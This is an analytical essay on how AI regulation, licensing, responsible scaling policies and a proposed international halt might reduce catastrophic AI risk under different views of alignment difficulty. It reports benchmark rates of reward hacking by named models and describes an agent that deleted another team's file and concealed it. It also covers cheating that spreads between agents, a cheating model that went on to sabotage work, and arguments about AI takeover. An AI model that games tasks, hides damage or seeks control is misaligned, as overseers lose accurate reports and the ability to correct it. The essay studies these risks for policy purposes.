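A law could improve evaluations without any scientific advance. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study contains a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and a legislature could require companies to allow this. If alignment is easy, such a rule catches careless companies, which can then apply a known fix. If alignment is moderately hard, researchers also learn from the tests which methods are starting to fail and how much time they may need. If alignment is very hard, an honest evaluator can still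 find that a model is dangerous but can't establish that it is safe. A pass may then do harm if it leads a government or a company to trust the model with more important work.

### What would a licence certify?

A licensing office needs a standard that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Stelling and colleagues borrow the form of such a standard from industries like aviation and nuclear power. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. It then pairs each sign of danger with a required safeguard. For example, if a model could help a novice carry out a major cyberattack, the company might have to show that its safeguards stop nearly all such requests. If the company can't meet the requirement, it pauses.

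All twelve AI companies assessed score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could check, so a licensing law would have to set the tolerance itself. Security against theft is the easiest part to regulate. A regulator could write a demanding rule now about protecting a model's weights, but would struggle to write one about whether the model is aligned. A company that matched its peers' strongest commitment on every point would score 74% for containment, which is mostly information security, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse by users. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%.

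Alignment difficulty also changes what a licence is worth, even if the office's test stays equally good. Suppose 100 companies each apply with one system, and the test passes 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose also that each unsafe system on the market independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Illustration: safe systems among 100 applicants | Unsafe share of licensed systems | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Relative reduction |
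|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 40 | 24% | 99.8% | 72% | 28% |
| 5 | 80% | nearly 100% | 86% | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | nearly 100% | 88% | 12% |

The office blocks four fifths of the unsafe systems in every row. The relative reduction in risk still falls as alignment gets harder, because more unsafe systems get through and any one of them can cause the catastrophe. If the unsafe systems all shared a fault that made them fail together, blocking most of them would achieve almost nothing in any row.

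The table also assumes that each company applies once. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, a company that tries five times has a 67% chance of getting a licence. The office would have to ask what the company changed between attempts and whether the change made the system safer or only better at passing the test.

When alignment is easy, refusing a licence works well, because the company can adopt methods its rivals already use and apply again. When alignment is moderately hard, refusal also adds time, as the time model describes, by delaying the company, and the prospect of a licence gives the company a reason to pay for research. When alignment is very hard, no developer can meet an adequate standard. The office must then either refuse everyone, which turns the mandate into a halt, or lower the standard and certify unsafe systems.

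Companies' frameworks suggest how a licensing office might lower its standard. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic's framework stated that the company might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. A licensing office could reason the same way and approve each new system because it was hardly worse than the last one it approved. Ana's low estimate of the law's effect is therefore partly a prediction about how officials will behave.

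### Safety practices that companies leave unused

One argument for mandates is that the main problem in AI safety is currently companies' failure to adopt known practices, more than a lack of new discoveries. If so, a legal duty to adopt those practices could reduce risk without waiting for a scientific advance.

AI models differ in how well they behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without mentioning it.

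| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the uncertainty is too small to explain a gap of 62 percentage points. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

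If one company can release a highly capable model that almost never cheats in these scenarios, its rivals could probably do much better than they do. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports the institute's view that cheating depends largely on how a company trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. The lagging companies may not know how to reduce cheating, since OpenAI may keep its methods secret. But a law could set a maximum cheating rate and let each company work out how to meet it.

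Companies also improve their models without such a law. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of the gap between the best and worst models would therefore close anyway, so the full gap overstates how much the law could achieve.

SaferAI's ratings measure unused practice more directly. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means exemplary treatment, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes nearly the same figures from SaferAI's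 ratings page, with 35% for Anthropic and 53% for the combined best scores.

The median company could therefore triple its score by copying commitments that other companies have already made, but it would still be 46 points short of full marks. It could earn some of those points without any new discoveries, for example by promising not to interfere with outside evaluators, a promise no company makes, but other points depend on methods that may not exist.

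| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and risk committees | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be poor because companies haven't adopted practices that banks and airlines worked out long ago, while risk analysis may be poor because better methods still need to be developed. Their figures support mandates most strongly for audits, clear lines of responsibility and security, and much less for loss of control, where companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

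The scores measure what companies have published, which may differ from what they do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models has the top score. Such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead scored the disclosed behaviour of 16 companies against the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. These scores also show uneven adoption, although they depend on what companies chose to disclose.

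Competition helps explain the neglect, and a mandate would bind all rivals equally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, concluded in 2025 that some companies were neglecting basic safeguards because no regulation set a common minimum standard. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), however, ranked the French company Mistral last, even though the European Union leads in AI safety regulation. The ranking shows that having a law is not enough, but it is weak evidence that regulation fails, because the index appeared in July and the European Commission gained its main enforcement powers in August.

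### Will today's good behaviour carry over?

People who think alignment is very hard can accept all this evidence and still expect little from mandates, on the grounds that methods that make today's models behave well may fail on far more capable ones. If they are right, a law that forced every company to match GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate would fix a fault in current products but leave most of the catastrophic risk in place.

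AI models already behave well in some settings but not in others. The Gray Swan test uses ordinary tasks, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models misbehave mostly on larger, harder tasks whose results are difficult to check. MIRI's report cites an early version of one such coding test, on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

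Whether agents cheat can also depend on whether they work in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. An evaluator who tested only single agents would have missed most of this cheating.

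None of these experiments involves a system far more capable than its overseers, so they can't show whether today's methods will work on one. Shah and colleagues write that supervision gets harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. The British institute warns that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

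The evidence on whether small faults grow into large ones is mixed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Three countermeasures worked, including preventing the cheating. The experiment makes a rule against cheating look more valuable, because a common, measurable fault may be one source of a rarer, more dangerous one. But the countermeasures worked on a model that researchers could still examine and correct.

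How long a mandate based on known methods would stay useful depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will grow without large jumps, so developers can try each method on slightly stronger models and notice when it begins to fail. If they are right, a law requiring good practice and fresh tests at every step could stay useful through several generations of models. But they leave the new risks from superintelligence to future work, and those are the risks that someone like Ana most doubts known methods can handle.

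## What do people who think alignment is very hard expect from governance?

Someone who expects little from a licensing law may still want governments to do a great deal. MIRI is the clearest example. For most of its history it worked on technical alignment research and building up the field, but in 2024 it made policy and public communication its main work. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI changed focus because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of the most capable AI for a very long time.

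MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. Its hopes had risen because policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. One colleague disagreed and wanted research to remain the priority, including research that would help regulators write safety standards.

MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research, meaning work on the most capable systems. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) described the goal as a worldwide shutdown of that work and argued that nothing less would save humanity from misaligned AI. If that is right, a halt has enormous leverage, while a mandate has almost none. But neither statement quantifies the risk that would remain after a halt, so neither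 gives an estimate of leverage.

### How one pessimist graded individual measures

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Nate Soares of MIRI assessed each request in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023).

| What the government asked about | Soares's verdict |
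|---|---|
| Managing risk as models grow | No growth is responsible now, but naming conditions for a pause is a good first step |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Harmless at worst, and sometimes useful |
| Reporting to government | Clearly good |
| Security of model weights | Good |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Does no harm |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Good infrastructure, especially if it helps to track down violators |
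| Research on AI risks | Important, but the request assumes that developers can fix problems as they appear |
| Monitoring misuse | Reasonable, but a weak defence against existential risk |
| Controls on training data | Fine, but minor |

Soares rejects almost none of these measures, but he values them for unusual reasons. He values evaluations mainly because they might show sooner that a shutdown is necessary and might slow the race a little. An optimist would value them because developers could fix the problems they found.

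He is less supportive of the kind of test a licensing office would need. One such test would require companies to show that they understand how a model works before they build a larger one. He thinks this is mostly not worth pursuing because a regulator would struggle to carry it out, and he would oppose it if it got in the way of a full halt. He also leaves alignment research off his list of government priorities because he doubts that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. His list consists of limits on computing power and capabilities, central monitoring of chips, an indefinite halt to the development of better chips, independent risk assessments, and a plan for what to do when the danger is close.

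Soares gave every company he assessed an F, though he thought some Fs were much higher than others and ranked Anthropic first and Meta last. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored Anthropic's answers at 82% and Google DeepMind's at 75%. The two assessments are compatible because the Leverhulme reviewers checked whether companies had done what the government asked, while Soares judged whether their policies were adequate to the danger. Soares also thought a "clearly good" reporting rule could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so his verdict on a policy doesn't show how much he expected it to reduce the risk.

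### Four paths, and why MIRI's researchers accept only one

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team and write for the team, not for MIRI as a whole. Their main concern is takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems seize control from humans, which they call loss of control. The table summarizes the conditions they set out for each response and gives their ratings of the danger.

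| Path | What it needs to succeed | Takeover | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation of private companies | Fairly easy alignment, and defences that keep up with AI-enabled weapons | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US national project to build superintelligence first | A secure lead, no war, alignment solved at speed, and leaders who don't abuse their power | High | Low | High | High |
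| Threats of sabotage between rival states | Each state can see its rivals' projects and disrupt them in time | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| An off switch, followed by a halt | International agreement, and enforcement that may have to last decades | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Barnett and Scher count security requirements, audits, inspections and compulsory safety standards as light-touch regulation, along with today's voluntary promises, so the category includes most of the mandates that governments have passed or proposed. They argue that no international agreement could currently ban misaligned AI while letting capabilities advance, because nobody can reliably tell which systems are misaligned. A national licensing office would have the same problem.

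The national project could fail in many ways, including theft of the models, war with China and a power grab at home. Their list also includes misalignment, which may happen because alignment is too hard or, even if it is easy, because the project is in a hurry. Their case against a government-led race therefore doesn't depend entirely on alignment being hard.

Threats of sabotage make countries hold back, because their rivals might hack or even bomb their data centres. This works only while each country can detect and disrupt a rival's project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. Even then, two countries that no longer feared each other might both build misaligned systems for profit.

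An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building one doesn't commit anyone to using it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. Barnett and Scher expect a halt to begin as a pause of months or years, perhaps after an emergency, and to become a moratorium that lasts as long as researchers need.

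They call the other three paths reckless and rate the risk of takeover as low only for the halt. But the ratings depend on how they describe each path, and they describe a halt that governments enforce, so the table hardly reflects the danger that governments never agree to one or that it collapses. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is not politically achievable at present, and they list its feasibility first among a dozen assumptions that readers might dispute, which also include the difficulty of alignment.

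The value of campaigning for a halt depends on how much the campaign raises the chance of a halt, as well as on how much a halt would lower the risk. Suppose a halt would lower the risk by 50 percentage points, and a campaign raises the chance of a halt by 2 points. The campaign then lowers the expected risk by 1 point. A campaign that raises the chance of a licensing law by 50 points achieves the same reduction if the law would lower the risk by 2 points. A pessimist could therefore believe that a halt would lower the risk 25 times as much as a licensing law and still have no reason to prefer campaigning for a halt.

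### The terms of the proposed halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone else from building it.

The central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much computation for its R1 model.

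To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and place inspectors where the chips run. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and the coalition would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues admit this is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation to train today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

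The ban on research is the least settled part of the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance but leaves open which research the ban should cover. The full draft of *An International Agreement* (2025) relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. It also allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make tracking plausible. But it concedes that a handful of people exploring a new kind of AI on common hardware would be much harder to find.

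The agreement's middle band requires approval for training, which is a form of licensing. Scher and colleagues object to licensing only for systems that might be capable of a takeover. They can accept it in the middle band because the ceiling is meant to keep every licensed model too weak to take over, so inspectors never have to certify that a dangerous system is aligned.

The halt would end once certain conditions were met. These might include a track record of several years of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods used would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but don't want to rely on it, as the time model would predict for people who think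 alignment may be very hard.

Scher and colleagues call a halt the only acceptable mitigation for takeover risk. That judgement depends on how much risk people should tolerate, as well as on what each policy would achieve. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A licensing law that cut the risk from 40% to 20% would achieve more than almost any policy in history, but it would still fail their standard. Their claim therefore doesn't show that they think mandates achieve nothing.

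### The argument, premise by premise

The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) distinguishes two claims in the book's case. The central claim is that building superintelligence causes catastrophe. The broader claim, which a government would need to accept before acting, is that it should end frontier development now by treaty. Getting from the first claim to the second requires several further premises. Some of the most useful objections come from the philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised the book and then debated it with Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

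The argument assumes that companies can reach superintelligence with methods like today's, perhaps soon. Those methods might stall instead, which would give alignment researchers more time and make a halt less urgent. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once such a model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one, which makes a late halt much harder than an early one.

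The next step in the argument is that superintelligence built this way would be misaligned and able to take over. Scher and colleagues point out that developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, and that models cheat and lie despite efforts to stop them. MacAskill thinks imperfect alignment may be survivable because, for example, a risk-averse AI might prefer a deal with humans to a gamble on seizing power. Bensinger answers that taking control will sometimes be the safer choice for the AI, and that it would have no reason to keep a promise once it was sure of winning. This is a good argument against treating risk aversion as a guarantee, but it doesn't establish that takeover is nearly certain.

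Their expectations depend heavily on whether AI can help solve alignment. MacAskill imagines people aligning a system slightly less capable than themselves, then using its help to align the next one, and so on. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the hard problems and safe enough to trust. Bensinger compares MacAskill's process to giving a general one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the general's loyalty while it is small is little evidence of what he will do once he could stage a coup.

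MacAskill answers that this shows only that the work might be insufficient. He asks how anyone can be so confident that AI assistance, extra time and safeguards would together make no meaningful difference. Scher and colleagues make a weaker claim here, that automated alignment research might work but relying on it is an irresponsible gamble. That is enough to justify caution, but it doesn't rule out mandates that improve the odds.

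The next premise is that a mandate can't separate safe systems from unsafe ones. MacAskill suggests avoiding this problem by banning certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained on very long tasks or systems with particular abilities. Officials can test for abilities more reliably than for motives, so such bans would be easier to enforce than a rule against misalignment. Bensinger says that MIRI is targeting the race to superintelligence and that narrow medical AI is a separate issue. A strict enough ban on dangerous abilities would in practice be a partial halt, and the two might disagree mostly about where to set the limit.

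A halt must also be possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest under certain conditions, contrary to the usual objection that every country would gain by cheating. Barnett and Scher give a reason: if superintelligence will probably be misaligned, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. This incentive is weaker the less a government believes that alignment is hard, and leaders who think their own scientists can align superintelligence still have a reason to race. It is also disputed whether a halt would last. In one example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cooperation holds for only 18.9 months.

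Finally, a halt has to do more good than harm. It would delay medical and economic benefits, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, arguing that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more and that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. That last argument still depends partly on the belief that alignment is very hard. If less drastic measures could reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, the case for a halt would be much weaker. Recommending a halt over those measures therefore requires believing that they would achieve little, and the main reason MIRI gives for believing this is that alignment is hard.

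### One halt or many partial measures?

MacAskill objected to the book's policy proposal as well as its arguments. He called the proposal extremely unlikely to happen and potentially harmful, since stopping the leading companies could let others catch up, and he thought it distracted people from more practical work. Bensinger took him to be asking governments to stand back. MacAskill denied this, saying that the option to slow AI down in the future would be extremely valuable and that he wanted society to have more ways to intervene, including monitoring computing power.

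He himself thinks takeover risk is high but not extreme. He gives a range of 1% to 40% for this general outlook and has put his own estimate between 1% and 10%. He argues that at that level of risk, people should pursue many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the fastest phase of AI progress.

Small measures can add up if each removes enough of the remaining risk. Ten measures that each removed a tenth of it would together remove 65%, taking a 10% risk down to 3.5%. If each removed only a hundredth, all ten would take an 80% risk down to about 72%. Both calculations assume that the measures work independently. If they all relied on the same alignment methods, and those methods failed on superintelligence, most of the ten would fail at once. MacAskill and Bensinger could therefore agree about every measure on the list but still disagree about how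 much risk the measures would remove together.

MacAskill and Bensinger also disagree about the effects of campaigning for a halt. MacAskill worries that people who hear that only a decades-long ban will save them may give up. He describes a potential donor who dismissed AI safety altogether because he equated it with stopping AI. Bensinger thinks that calling a policy unrealistic can help make it unrealistic, and that people who would support a halt under certain conditions should say so loudly. Neither offers evidence about which effect is larger.

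By the end, Bensinger thought he and MacAskill probably agreed on most of what matters for policy, such as monitoring computing power extensively and keeping open the option of a slowdown. One real disagreement remained, over timing. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress now is good, partly because society would recognize the danger earlier, whereas MIRI wants development to stop as soon as possible.

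### Mandates as steps towards a halt

A pessimist can value a mandate because it can make stronger measures, such as a halt, possible later. Governments can't enforce a halt unless they know where the chips are, can check how companies use them, and have the legal power to intervene. Barnett and Scher name export controls and transparency rules among the modest measures that could make an off switch easier to build. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between countries. In 2023, Soares described the ability to identify everyone who is building AI as key infrastructure for dealing with bigger problems later.

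This indirect value can exceed the direct one. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 80% without a halt and 30% with one. A reporting law that exposes faults might directly lower the risk by only 1 percentage point. If the law also raised the chance of a halt from 4% to 8%, that would lower the risk by another 2 points.

A law might also have the opposite effect, by reassuring voters and politicians and making them less willing to support anything stronger. If it lowered the chance of a halt from 4% to 1%, the resulting loss of 1.5 points would outweigh the direct gain. Nobody has measured either effect, and one could find historical examples of both.

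Some mandates are also much better steps toward a halt than others. Registering large chip clusters would help directly. Officials can learn from California's incident reports what has gone wrong, but not where the computing power is. The European Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal is closer to what a halt would need, but a halt has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. An expert asked how far a reporting law would lower the risk must decide whether to count the chance that it leads to tougher measures, and two equally pessimistic experts could give very different answers for that reason alone.

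## What do people who see racing and misuse as the main drivers expect from governance?

People who blame racing should expect a lot from a rule that binds every competitor, because no company would fall behind by obeying it. People who blame misuse expect a lot from rules because many defences against human attackers already exist. Researchers have quantified both expectations, using a game-theory model of racing and a survey of experts on biological risk.

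### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

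A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, with every level equally likely, so μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If μ is 1, the largest possible advantage in skill equals the advantage from dropping every precaution. If μ is 4, the skill advantage can be four times as large as that, and cutting corners helps a team much less.

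Each team lowers its safety until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra chance of disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all n teams choose the safety level s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. The results below come from other formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's.

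| Illustration: chance of disaster | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a greater role for skill (a higher μ). Having fewer teams usually helps too, but when each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can lower the risk. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. For example, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

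Making every team's skill public can raise the risk. A leader can be careful if it knows its nearest rival is far behind, but not if it knows the race is close. In the fourth row, publication raises the risk from 8% to 23%, though it can lower the risk when teams are less hostile, as in the third row. A reporting rule that told companies how close their rivals were could therefore make the race more dangerous. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement needs.

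### What changes when a rule binds every team

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave this equilibrium, but they don't calculate what an agreement would achieve. Their assumptions are enough to work it out. If every team must take the same precautions, the precautions lower every team's score by the same amount, and skill alone decides the winner. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, a rule that raises safety from 0.5 to 1 doubles each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, so both teams should want the rule even if they care only about themselves.

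A law may not reach every team. In the next table, μ and e stay at 1 and no team knows any skill level. The law forces some teams to take full precautions, and the others respond in whatever way suits them best.

| Illustration: teams the law binds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None of two | 50% |
| One of two | 12% |
| Both | 0% |
| None of five | 80% |
| One of five | 75% |
| Four of five | 23% |
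| All five | 0% |

Binding one team of five to safety precautions achieves very little because the other four still race each other. If four are bound and one holds out, the holdout does less damage than one might fear. It has an advantage over its careful rivals, so it can keep many of its own precautions and still expect to win more often than they do.

The zeros in the table depend on an assumption about alignment, that full precautions always work. Suppose instead that full precautions work with probability q, and that weaker ones are proportionally less effective. The teams then take the same precautions as before, because q reduces the value of winning and the loss from a disaster equally. With two teams, a law that binds both lowers the risk from 50% to 0% if q is 100%, from 75% to 50% if q is 50%, and from 97.5% to 95% if q is 5%. So an expert who fully accepts this account of racing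 can still expect a binding rule to barely reduce the risk, if they think the best known precautions would nearly always fail.

The model also gives every team the same view of the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the latest overhaul of its safety policy, doubts that real companies share one view. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. A company that thinks disaster is unlikely has little reason to want a rule that makes everyone careful, so a government would have to impose one.

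### From voluntary standards to law

Karnofsky nevertheless puts a lot of work into standards. He wants to reduce risk at the margin, and he rejects Yudkowsky's logistic curve, which implies that disaster remains almost certain without a dramatic improvement. If Karnofsky is right, a loose standard is worth having, and so are better information security, more alignment research and a leading company that takes more care than its rivals. Each can help even if it only partly succeeds or the others fail.

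Weak standards can also grow into strong ones. A few companies might adopt a rough rule about dangerous capabilities, and companies that refused might then find it harder to attract staff and customers. Auditors and test designers would gain experience, and a government that later decided to regulate could hire them and copy their methods. The early rules can change what most companies do even if a determined company could evade them.

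In 2023 Karnofsky worked on one such standard with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that developers state what level of capability their current protections can handle, and when they would have to stop training or releasing models until the protections improved. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but voluntary promises would not be enough.

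In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a very good policy, effectively implemented, could cut the risk "dramatically", perhaps by a factor of ten. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to stop. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

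Cutting a 10% risk tenfold leaves a 1% risk, which Christiano agreed was still a lot for private companies to impose on the world. He added that somebody more pessimistic might expect the risk to stay above 10% even if every developer had a very good policy. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult. He was less sure that pausing large training runs only in the West would help, because, like Bostrom, he thought development might move to countries with laxer rules or speed up sharply after the pause.

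Christiano explained in the discussion below his post that his figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI, with standards that flag more than 90% of unsafe systems. He was imagining a great deal of political will, though significantly less than an immediate global moratorium would need, so the figure does not apply to a modest reporting law.

One commenter called the tenfold claim "wild" because of how hard alignment might be. The commenter argued that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of at most a few years, which might be far too short. Christiano answered that good policies would force a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He argued that, with a huge industry waiting, about a thousand times more effort could go into the problem than in a low-effort attempt. If researchers still failed, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that the world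 could hold off for many years.

The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove no more than about 5% of the risk, then settled on about 20%, and called this probably their biggest crux. On the flat version of Cotton-Barratt's curve, with difficulty spread evenly over four powers of ten, a thousandfold increase can add 75 percentage points to the chance of success. For the gain to be only 20 points, difficulty would have to span fifteen powers of ten, or much of the doubt would have to be about something that effort can't fix. The commenter did have such a doubt, about whether anyone could reliably tell a safe system from an unsafe one as systems passed human level.

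The disagreement therefore did depend on beliefs about alignment difficulty, though part of the gap arose because the two had different policies in mind. After another participant argued that national and international policies can have very large effects, the commenter raised their estimate of how much strong regulation would reduce the risk from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. This changed the relative reduction from about 13% to 20%, still far below Christiano's 90%. The commenter had also guessed that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew that forecast in March 2026.

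### What became of the scaling policies

The policies have partly spread from company to company, and from companies to law. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have put the same idea into law. But in February 2026 Karnofsky saw no law close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what companies already do.

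That month Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate section for those recommendations. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to slow government action, ambiguous test results, and requirements at higher capability levels that a company might be unable to meet alone.

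Biology shows why the ambiguity matters for Christiano's argument. Anthropic's models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models are released before the results arrive. The warning signs came early, as Christiano expected, but they were too unclear to persuade other companies or governments to act.

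Karnofsky also describes feeling enormous pressure under the old policy to find that a model hadn't crossed the next threshold, because finding that it had would have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A legal duty to pause would create the same pressure at every company that tested its own models, which is a good reason to have somebody else do the testing.

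Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. They also point out that if Anthropic believes it can't act alone, it should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

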